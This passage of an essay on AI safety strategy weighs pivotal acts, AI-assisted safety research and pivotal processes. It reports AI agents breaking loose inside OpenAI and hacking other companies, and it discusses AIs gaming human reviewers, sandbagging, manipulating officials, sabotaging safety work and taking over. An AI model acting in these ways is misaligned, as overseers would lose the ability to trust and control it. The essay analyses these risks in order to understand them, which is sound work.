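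Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. People could no longer verify, disclose and patch them as fast as the AI found them. This is a weakness in any plan to use a potentially harmful ability for good, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to patch them all. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

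Some specialists thought the alarm was exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but said the evidence did not justify the reaction (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, in a field that was already moving quickly.

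Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding flaws from developing exploits (working methods of taking advantage of a flaw), two abilities that headlines had merged. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits and well past OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in practice. The number of reported flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search, and Anthropic had backed the initiative with more than $100 million. The ten thousand flaws might therefore reflect a better model, a bigger budget or both.

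Epoch AI's result counts slightly against the strongest version of the red-car analogy. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are closely related tasks, yet a model may have improved sharply at one and not the other. Unfortunately, the clear gain was in exploiting flaws, which is closer to attack. Defenders also use exploits, for instance to show that a flaw is serious enough to repair first, but they can patch a flaw without one.

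Withholding Mythos Preview from the public did not keep its abilities scarce for long. Five weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits. By September, OpenAI's Astra model had reached what the company classes as a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

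### Narrow systems and restricted general ones

None of this rules out a purpose-built narrow system that has the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. Claude is a general model, and its developers train it to write code and work on computers as well as to do mathematics. That it can both prove theorems and find security flaws does not show whether training in mathematics alone would have taught it to find those flaws. Yudkowsky's alarm and Snider's optimism both rest on what Claude did, so neither can settle whether the abilities can be separated.

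A better test would be to train a system only on formal mathematics until it reaches the research frontier, then measure how readily it learns to hack or persuade. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to making opposing predictions about such systems. Ngo thought that narrow AI could surpass people of low ability at science, and that it would then be odd for it to stall in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that training without much general intelligence would stop producing gains before the AI reached even the bottom of that range. If the system made original mathematical discoveries but had no talent for anything else, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If it learned to hack after a few hours of practice, that would be evidence against Ngo's.

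The general models got to the Riemann hypothesis first, though, which matters for Yudkowsky's claim about what happens by default. A safe specialized model that arrives years after a dangerous general one cannot end the risk period in time. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer the general model, since customers will pay for one that writes both software and proofs.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI limit the use of dangerous abilities that their models already have. Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three levels of access, with fewer of the automatic filters that block risky requests. These filters would be unnecessary if the models lacked the abilities. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Someone who steals a model or gets around its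 filters can still use its dangerous abilities.

Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of limit, refusing to drive blue cars, from being unable to drive them, and he did not dismiss it. In 2021 he guessed that the first workable alignment method, if anyone found one, would be 98 percent keeping the AI from thinking about topics close to dangerous inventions, and 2 percent letting it think about one such topic without devising anything fatal. But he was describing a limit on the AI's own thoughts, which would have to hold while it did something pivotal. The filters of 2026 mostly judge requests and answers. They can work well against a human criminal, but that doesn't show that a much more capable AI would respect a limit on its own thoughts.

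## The proposed interventions and what each would require

Developers who built an AI that thinks about a single dangerous topic, as in Yudkowsky's guess, would still have to choose the topic. The interventions most often discussed are disabling the world's AI hardware, running human researchers as software, enhancing human intelligence, and using AI to win over governments. They differ in what the AI has to do, which abilities that takes, how bad a mistake would be, how long the protection lasts, and who would resist.

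### Disabling the world's AI hardware

The AI would find every chip that could train or run a dangerous system and disable it before the owners could hide or defend it. It would have to recognise those chips among billions of other devices, reach them in military bunkers as well as commercial data centres, and leave hospitals and power grids running. Yudkowsky's version also needs molecular-scale nanotechnology. As he points out in *AGI Ruin*, the operators would have authorised the system to build it, so they could no longer treat work on nanotechnology as evidence that something had gone wrong.

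If the AI aims too broadly, it wrecks equipment that people depend on or harms the people themselves. Aiming too narrowly is also dangerous. If the machines miss 5 percent of the world's chips, and all of those are in one state's hidden facility, that state will own nearly all the AI hardware outside the developer's buildings and have a strong reason to use it quickly. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how hard it is to destroy every target. An engineer who joined the debate over Critch's first essay noted that the worm's makers, probably two states, had one known type of target and still destroyed only perhaps 10 percent of the centrifuges.

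The protection lasts until somebody rebuilds the factories, and the industry would not have to recover fully to end it. If researchers halve the computing needed for a dangerous system every year, after six years they need only a sixty-fourth as many chips. A developer who wants lasting safety therefore has to stop the rebuilding as well.

Practically every government would resist a team that melted the world's GPUs. One critic asked what the team would do the next day, when every state regarded it as an enemy. It would need an AI that could hold off all their armies, and would then have to take over the governments or persuade them to go along. A defender of the idea suggested machines that stay in the environment and keep destroying new GPUs. The critic expected people to respond by designing chips that fell outside the machines' definition of a GPU. Somebody would then have to act as a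 government, continually revising the definition and enforcing it against the whole world.

If burning the GPUs once is not enough, the example doesn't even set an upper limit on P, the capability the protective task requires. The critic suspected that an AI able to manage the aftermath safely would be about as hard to build as a fully aligned one, in which case the plan loses its main attraction.

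### Running human researchers as software

Arbital's example of copying fifty researchers and running the copies at 10,000 times normal speed doesn't involve attacking anyone. According to the entry, now on LessWrong, the AI that builds the brain scanner must not model human minds in great detail, so it has to find a way to copy brains accurately without simulating whole ones as tests. The AI still needs molecular nanotechnology, which makes it about as dangerous as the chip-destroying system. But it works in a laboratory, where people can inspect the scanner before anyone uses it, and that should make the task easier to align.

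Each member of the group does about 27 years of thinking per calendar day, which adds up to roughly 1,370 researcher-years a day. After 90 days, each has lived through almost 2,500 years, and the group has done about 123,000 researcher-years of work. A field of 500 people working at normal speed would need nearly 250 years to do the same amount.

The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, because only their thinking speeds up. A week-long computer experiment would take 192 years from their point of view, so they would have to rely mostly on theory and very short tests. They would also still be the same fifty people, so if they all shared a mistaken assumption, they could spend centuries building on it. Nobody knows whether a person could stay sane or interested for that long. Extra time also wouldn't show them whether their final answer was right. To find out, they would have to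 apply it to a superintelligence that could kill everyone if they were wrong.

Errors in copying a brain are harder to notice than errors in a chip-destroying machine. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron within a second, but little of the processes that take longer than about five seconds, and thinking depends on those too. Engineers would fill such gaps by trying things until the emulation seemed to work. The result might talk like the original person but have subtly different values. Benson-Tilsen also worries about partial success, because a half-working emulation could be a major advance towards AGI, and its size would not be limited by a skull, as an enhanced human's brain would be.

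The emulations don't stop rival projects, so the protection lasts only as long as their lead. A six-month lead gives each researcher about 5,000 subjective years. One defender of pivotal acts proposed a more active role, with thousands of fast emulations monitoring AI projects worldwide and intervening locally before anything dangerous happens. This is more precise than destroying all the hardware, but it brings back the problem of one group policing everyone else. Even without the policing, a government would probably try to seize or shut down a private company's project if it learned that the staff were gaining 27 years on everyone else each day. Some of the researchers might object too.

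### Enhancing human intelligence

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares now put more hope in people than in a pivotal AI. According to a footnote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, both think that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would rather leave it to smarter people, and uploading was one way they had in mind to produce them. In an August 2026 debate recorded in gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, Yudkowsky still said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. His opponent, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, signalled strong disagreement.

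Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human researchers' belief that they have solved alignment is not yet good evidence that they have. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept mistaking false insights for real ones. People a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice when they were rationalising and reach the point where the ideas they expected to work did work. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so their motives would be far easier to understand than an AI's.

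This plan requires very little of the AI. A system specialised in biotechnology might speed up the research, but people might manage without it. P is therefore low, possibly below what humans can already do unaided. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because enhancement doesn't stop other developers. He and Soares say that enhancement is not "a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", and that governments have to halt the race first.

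#### How long it would take

Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, but they say that many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, in addition to the time needed to enhance them. *FAQ*, a 2026 defence of reprogenetics (changing the genes of future children), estimates that the children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so the method would be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. Enhancing adults would probably also take decades, because nobody has a method that clearly works and each experiment would last for months or years. If we allow 20 years for the first children to grow up and 10 for their research, a halt would have to last perhaps 30 years.

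It is also unclear how far enhancement could go. Benson-Tilsen wants many people seven standard deviations above the average in ability, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. He calculates that existing genetic data could add a little over three standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. That is less than half of what he wants, unless the parents start well above average or the data improve. He optimistically puts the limit for editing genes in adult brains at two to three standard deviations.

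The *FAQ* nevertheless argues that speeding up a slow solution is worth the effort. Suppose that each year, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has a 5 percent chance of arriving. The chance that it has not arrived after 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9 percent, and after 50 years it is 7.7 percent. Finishing the solution in year 40 instead of year 50 therefore reduces the risk that AGI arrives first by about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent a year the benefit falls to 1 point, and at 25 percent to about a thousandth of a point. The argument works only for people who think AGI is likely to be far off, or who expect a halt. One reason the *FAQ* gives for doubting short forecasts is that AI is still much worse than people at coming up with good new concepts, but AI's mathematical work in 2026 may weaken that reason.

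#### Mistakes and opposition

A biological mistake would harm the people concerned, including children who could not consent, but would not endanger everyone. Enhancing the wrong people would be a more serious error. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 forum post in favour of enhancement, thought "unaligned" geniuses might be even more frightening than unaligned AI, since they would still have human tribalism and biases. The commenter wanted to build aligned AI first and use it to develop enhancement safely. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is reasonable to worry about enhanced people seizing power. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work inside a well-designed institution. Each of these steps is difficult, but societies do have some experience in dealing with ambitious people.

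If enhancement worked, its benefits could last for generations. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for collaborators on the book's website, argues that smarter people would be valuable even if they never solved alignment, because they could design better treaties and institutions. Faster progress in medicine and science would also give companies less of an excuse to rush to build superhuman AI.

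Benson-Tilsen calls changing the genes of future children the most politically contentious approach. Little money has gone into any of the approaches so far. According to *SFF's HSEE grant round*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on human enhancement and empowerment in a year.

### Moving governments with evidence or persuasion

An AI could also help indirectly by convincing governments to stop dangerous development. Critch wants companies to show influential, neutral outsiders what their systems can do before anyone reaches AGI. These demonstrations don't require superhuman ability, since companies' existing systems can provide the evidence.

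The events of 2026 partly tested the idea that a frightening demonstration would lead governments to halt frontier AI development. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. No government has halted frontier development in response. Part of the reason may be that the people who accept the evidence can't act on it. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that various officials in Washington agree with them but can't solve the problem without the support of many more officials, in the United States and abroad.

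Sceptics had expected this, and in 2022 several pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Its risks are easier to understand than those of AI and far less money depends on it, yet governments had not banned it. About a year later, one of these sceptics conceded that the world had moved at least marginally closer to stopping AI research than the comparison had suggested. The comparison is also imperfect because a new pathogen threatens individuals more than it threatens states, whereas an AI that could plausibly overthrow a government might get that government's full attention.

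#### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

If honest evidence is too weak, a developer may be tempted to ask the AI for something more persuasive. One way to tell evidence from manipulation is to ask how well the same message would have worked if its claim were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a type of AI is dangerous, and sees a demonstration that would succeed 80 percent of the time if the AI is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. The official should now put the chance of danger at about 67 percent. Suppose instead that an AI writes a campaign, fitted to the official's career and fears, that convinces nine people in ten whether or not the danger is real. The campaign will probably convince the official, but it is no evidence of danger, so the official's estimate should stay at 20 percent.

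By this standard, the better an AI becomes at persuading people of anything, the less anyone should infer from having been persuaded. Nobody can repeat a private conversation with a minister the way other laboratories can repeat a demonstration. *AGI Ruin* classes an AI as dangerous if it has a two-way channel to people and is smart enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery". A developer who asks an AI for irresistible arguments is asking for that ability and providing the channel.

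A mistaken demonstration can do only limited harm because others can expose it. A successful manipulation could commit governments to a bad policy or leave them unknowingly following the wishes of the developer or the AI. If they discovered the manipulation, they would have good reason to dismiss honest evidence too. Protection based on real conviction lasts only as long as governments remain convinced and keep enforcing their rules, so it has to survive elections and lobbying by companies that lose money. It also has to apply everywhere. Yudkowsky observes that even if somebody stopped Facebook's AI lab, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

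### Factories, materials and time

The engineer who brought up Stuxnet had a more general objection to these plans. In their experience, thinking of a solution was probably less than 1 percent of the effort in an engineering project, and the rest was building it and finding out why it didn't work. If so, an AI that designed everything instantly would shorten a 1,000-day project by about ten days. In 2022 ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took more than a year. Novel machines also need novel factories, which cost billions, require permits and employ people who talk about their work, so rivals and governments would notice long before the machines were ready.

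Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to bypass ordinary industry and quickly build its own. Nobody can test that yet, but the engineer's estimate comes from human projects, and an AI might also save time in the testing and management that make up the other 99 percent.

Whether the objection undermines pivotal acts depends on whom construction slows down. In the threshold model, the leader's time to act increases by the time it takes to build the means of catastrophe and decreases by the time it takes to build the protection. In the chip case, the leader's time to act was minus six months before counting construction. If the chip-destroying machines take a year to build and a misaligned AI needs to build nothing, it falls to minus 18 months. If the means of catastrophe also take a year to build, the two delays cancel out and the leader is still six months too late.

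The engineer agreed that a rogue AI would face the same delays, so slow factories make rescues harder and also make the world somewhat safer. But machines that must destroy every AI chip without hurting anyone need more testing than machines whose maker doesn't care whom they hurt.

### Time pressure inside the winning group

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time* (2024) that even if the developer overcomes all this and no outside rival is left, the people in charge may still run out of time because of one another.

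Cederborg's main scenario combines enhancement with emulation. A group of people keeps improving a method of making themselves smarter, and as a precaution uses each new version on only a quarter of its members. A limited AI then uploads them all, gives them unlimited time and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. By majority vote, the group can launch a far more powerful AI that will run the world, or take the vote away from members whom the method has damaged. The most recently enhanced members eventually realise that their values have changed. They may lose their votes if the others find out, so they can influence the final AI only if it is launched soon. They are also the most persuasive people in the group.

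They might therefore push through an old proposal that nobody has properly examined. Cederborg gives the example of a published proposal with a flaw that people overlooked for years. Under this proposal, an AI would act on the idealised wishes of all humanity, combined through a kind of parliament. The parliament would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and Cederborg considers the likely result far worse than extinction.

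The scenario depends on many specific details, and Cederborg admits that each one makes it less likely. He uses it to refute the claim that no such path exists. A second, simpler version is more worrying because it needs only ordinary politics. Suppose launching the final AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and 70 percent of voters now support a particular design, but that share falls by half a point a year. Its supporters will lose the ability to launch it in less than seven years, even though no rival is threatening them, and they may prefer a risky launch to none.

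A plan to remove all rivals is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who decides what happens next and how those people can safely wait.

### Trading technical for political ability

One of Critch's readers said that plans of this kind involve a trade-off between technical and political ability. Realistic plans need some of both, but someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed would need no special technology.

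The reader concluded from this that developers should use the weakest and least general AI that can do the job. They should also prepare politically before a crisis, because a shock changes what officials care about without making them more competent. For example, someone with vaccine factories and trial designs ready when Covid-19 arrived would have found it much easier to get quick approval.

Enhancement fits the trade-off well because it needs little from AI but a great deal from governments, which would have to maintain a halt for decades. Disabling hardware seems at first to require the opposite. Afterward, however, the developer needs either the consent of other countries or the power to do without it permanently, so the technical ability has only postponed the political problem and made people angrier about it. Manipulation would use technical ability to create political support directly,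 but that support may vanish once people learn how the developer obtained it. Honest evidence builds support more slowly but gives officials less reason to feel cheated later.

| Intervention | What the AI does | Abilities needed | If it errs | How long protection lasts | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling AI hardware | Finds and disables AI chips everywhere | Molecular engineering or hacking on a global scale, then defence against states | Harms bystanders, or leaves one rival with most of the chips | Until factories recover, unless the developer keeps control | Nearly every government |
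| Emulating researchers | Builds brain scanners and fast emulations | Molecular engineering, with little modelling of minds | Copies with altered values, or a shortcut to AGI for others | As long as the researchers' lead | States that fear the owner's power |
| Enhancing intelligence | Speeds up biotechnology, if people use it at all | Narrow skill in biology | Harm to individuals, or a power grab by enhanced people | None without a halt of perhaps thirty years | Opponents of genetic enhancement, and of the halt |
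| Reproducible evidence | Demonstrates dangerous abilities | Those that current systems have | Others can expose the mistake | While governments stay convinced | AI companies and unconvinced states |
| Manipulation | Changes officials' minds whatever the truth | Superhuman persuasion | Hidden control of governments | Until people discover it | Anyone who finds out |

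## Reducing the danger through many smaller contributions

Each of those plans relies mainly on one intervention. Paul Christiano thinks the search for such an intervention leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, he argues that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the danger even if none of their actions was pivotal.

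According to Christiano, aligned AIs can reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy here means easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as unpatched computers or mispriced shares. An escaped AI might pay for its computing by buying underpriced shares that human traders had missed. If thousands of well-behaved AI traders had already bought those shares, the escaped AI would earn little and would have to get its computing some other way.

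This picture depends on gradual progress. Christiano expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or transformed human research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited to strike, because training favours systems that do impressive things. A hostile AI would therefore face other strong AIs and better defences than today's.

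Christiano sees a good chance that AI systems will seize power abruptly and permanently, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects researchers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. But developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

Many measures that look unimportant individually could together reduce the risk substantially. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent a year, and ten measures each remove 7 percent of whatever risk remains. Together they cut the annual risk to 4.8 percent, which doubles the time before a catastrophe becomes more likely than not, from about seven years to 14. The measures would have to keep improving to end the risk period. This calculation is valid only if they fail independently, which is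 doubtful if the same AI model designed all ten.

### A range in which AI is useful but manageable

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this view into a strategy in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He calls the combined effect of many actions by many agents a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He proposes using AI labour to strengthen people's ability to develop more capable AI safely, judge how risky it is, and hold back when necessary. For example, AIs could run alignment experiments or design inspection technology that makes an agreement between rivals credible. Carlsmith singles out forecasting as a promising task because forecasts can soon be scored numerically against what happens. He doubts that the best use of a safety budget is using up "free energy", the opportunities a rogue AI could otherwise exploit to gain power.

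He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use AI they can already trust to improve safety, which lets them safely use stronger AI. The strategy works if the safety loop either outpaces the capability loop or gives people the means to restrain it.

The best time for this is what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. It resembles the safe window between the thresholds P and D, except that the AIs only have to contribute, and people can raise the upper end. For instance, if an AI could take over only by copying itself onto badly secured servers, securing those servers would extend the sweet spot. The "spicy zone" is above the sweet spot, where AIs could disempower humanity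 and people rely on them to choose not to. Developers can still use AI for safety there, but only if they have made enough progress on alignment.

Carlsmith admits that there may be no sweet spot, or that AI may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. His three main worries about the strategy are that people may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, that AIs that want power may sabotage it, and that any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. His practical worries include that the skills needed to automate capability research may arrive well before those needed for safety, and that companies may invest too little.

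The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised the essay in the comments for classifying the arguments people make about AI rather than the problems that future AIs will pose. He argued that humanity's survival depends on what every developer can safely build and does build, so it is unclear whose range the model describes. Carlsmith conceded that he might be too anchored on the existing debate, but said he had discussed the role of several developers in an earlier essay and had deliberately chosen a simpler model. The omission matters because a careful company that stays in the sweet spot gains little if a competitor leaves it.

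### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, and discusses it in his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The idea was already disputed in 2021, when Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

Yudkowsky replied that having an AI solve alignment would be more dangerous than having one engineer molecular machines, which he already considered lethally dangerous. The AI would have to write AI code, which could help it build a more powerful successor, and model human psychology in great detail, which could help it manipulate its overseers. He thought that developers who could align such a system well enough should first use their methods on a less demanding pivotal act. Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems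 was safer than trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever people call the task.

AI companies now use agents to write AI code every day, so at least the easier part of that work has been possible without catastrophe. This weakens a literal reading of Yudkowsky's warning, but he was describing a system that could solve alignment, and no existing system has done so.

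Yudkowsky also argues that people could not check an alignment solution that an AI gave them. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. The Riemann proof is an extreme example, since people certified it within a day. But alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker, and checking can fail in several ways.

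The decisive test of a method may be too dangerous to run, because the method may succeed on every system weak enough to experiment on and fail on the first one that could take over. Dividing the work may not help either. Christiano has hoped that people could break a hard task into small steps and check each separately, as they do with a formal proof. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theory, objects that a complex informal argument may require readers to learn a new way of thinking, which they can't do from one small piece of it. There may also be too much to check, as when Project Glasswing found software flaws faster than people could verify them.

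The most serious difficulty arises when the AI tries to pass the check rather than do good work. Suppose it submits 100 alignment proposals, of which five are sound, and reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones. If they also accept 1 percent of the unsound ones, about 83 percent of the proposals they accept are sound. If they accept 10 percent of the unsound ones, that share falls to 32 percent. If the AI has learned what convinces them and they accept half of the unsound ones, it falls to 9 percent. In that last case the reviewers would do better to ignore the AI, even though they recognise sound work as well as they did in the other two.

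Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, on systems too weak to do much harm. Kosoy is less sure that training will expose it. An AI trained in a field with plenty of data could fail on purpose when it works in a field with little, while seeming to do its best. Alignment research may well be a field with little data.

### Whether defenders have to stop every dangerous AI

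Automated research protects people only if its results are used, and careless developers may not use them. In October 2022 Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that even a world full of well-behaved AIs is in danger unless its defenders stop every dangerous one. Max Ra quotes a passage in a comment from Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that lists advantages an out-of-control AGI would have over a good one. It could steal resources, spread disinformation and cause wars or pandemics, and it would not have to coordinate people who disagree.

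*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds the "many-to-one" problem, which people who patch software already face, since one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker. If 20 dangerous AIs appear and defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only 36 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, defenders would need a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one.

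This calculation assumes that any AI that gets through destroys the world. Christiano would dispute that, because in his scenario an attacker that gets past one defence still faces rivals with comparable abilities and far more resources. The balance between attack and defence also differs between fields. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that the nanotechnology example supports a pre-emptive pivotal act only because it assumes that attack is easier than defence. If defence were just as easy, building defences would make at least as much sense. However, a superintelligence would then choose a different weapon, so defenders can't rely on being strong in one field.

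If Byrnes is right, that strengthens the case for a pivotal act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even obedient AGIs would be disastrous once many groups had them, because the first to attack would probably win. It predicts that the first groups with an AGI will foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. Patching software and improving vaccines would remove that incentive only if they made a first strike unlikely to succeed.

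Kosoy takes a middle position. She shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which carries many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments, and would rather talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. Such a system could be one machine, a network run by many states, or something nobody has thought of, so her position doesn't commit anyone to a single dramatic action by one company. But it keeps the hardest technical requirement, which is aligned AI capable enough to defend against hostile AI. Defending against a superintelligence requires an aligned AI that is close to superintelligent itself.

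### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would contribute to research in small ways well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time it could do that, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research. Measurements from 2026 suggest that AI is close to doubling the pace of AI research.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks writing inference code, which runs finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate on all the researchers'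 work could be lower.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied AI's effect on a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They found that the company's combined benchmark score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI provides 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

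This estimate is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

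In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. If so, AI can speed up research considerably before it is capable of causing a catastrophe, which is some evidence that Carlsmith's sweet spot exists. But the sweet spot may be short. METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs improve AI without human help, is less than a year away. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

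### Whether protection speeds up as much as capability

None of these figures measures how much faster alignment research is going. Kosoy questions Christiano's assumption that it will keep up, because researchers may find it much easier to specify exactly what they want in capability research, which would make training data easier to produce. METR's finding about well-specified tasks is consistent with that worry. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and a safety team with a smaller budget would get less help from the same models.

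Even speeding up both kinds of research by the same factor might not be enough, because it doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at the old pace AI would become able to take over in six years, while adequate protection would take seven. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, it becomes able to take over in three years and the protection is ready in three and a half. The protection is still too late, by six months instead of a year.

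Some protective work won't speed up at all, because states have to ratify agreements and technicians have to install equipment. The table shows what happens if such work takes up one of the seven years.

| Case | Dangerous AI arrives after | Protection is ready after | Protection is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 6 years | 7 years | 1 year |
| All work doubles in speed | 3 years | 3.5 years | 6 months |
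| Research doubles in speed, but one year of protective work doesn't | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| The same, with a one-year pause in capability research once AI is helping | 4 years | 4 years | No delay |
| The same, with the pause before AI can help | 4 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |

In the third case, protective research would have to run at three times its old speed to be ready in time. The last two rows illustrate why Carlsmith suggests saving limited restraint for the sweet spot, where a year's pause achieves twice as much research. He recognises that developers who race ahead and promise to pause at the last moment may not do so, and that an earlier pause could give them practice that makes a later one easier. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down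 voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

The speed-up might also exceed two. Christiano modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is the level of capability. Growth is smooth, but x becomes infinite after 1/x years, so at a level of 0.2 there are five years left. Kosoy suggests that an AI designed specifically for self-improvement might follow a steeper curve, which starts below the old one and then overtakes it. If the new curve is dx/dt = 10x² and the two cross at 0.2, the remaining time falls from five years to six months. Capability doesn't jump at the crossing, so a developer who measured only the current level would get no warning.

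Christiano expects gradual progress, but in 2022 he thought AI would probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, and he saw a real chance that it would take only months. He wrote that this speed makes alignment harder and that people did not seem collectively prepared for it.

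## One actor or many: how a distributed process would work

The many small contributions Christiano describes could come from people with no common plan. But the participants in the pivotal process Critch recommends in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* deliberately aim for a particular safe outcome.

Critch thinks a process would be safer because it doesn't have to change the whole world at once. If one country's equipment turns out to be faulty, for example, other countries can correct the design before they install it. He also thinks a process would be easier, partly because nobody has to recruit developers who are willing to violate other people's property and borders. He admits that a process takes more coordination, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

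### The AI immune system as an act and as a process

Critch's "AI immune system" is a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters. He describes it in one sentence and says it needs many more details. At a minimum, somebody would have to harden the world's computers against intrusion, detect rogue AI, decide when to respond, and shut down the equipment it runs on.

It would be a pivotal act if one company's AGI rewrote everybody's software, tapped the world's network traffic and placed an emitter beside every data centre, and the company's directors decided when to fire the emitters. It would be a pivotal process, even with identical programs and devices, if many actors divided the work. Manufacturers and software makers would secure their own products, while network operators and cloud companies would monitor their own systems. Governments would agree on rules for declaring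 an emergency, and each would require the data centres on its territory to install a shutdown device.

### Hardening the world's computers

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant. He wondered whether AIs with superhuman security skills would have to rewrite the world's systems so that nobody could hack them, even through hardware flaws. He mentioned Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts parts of a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring parts.

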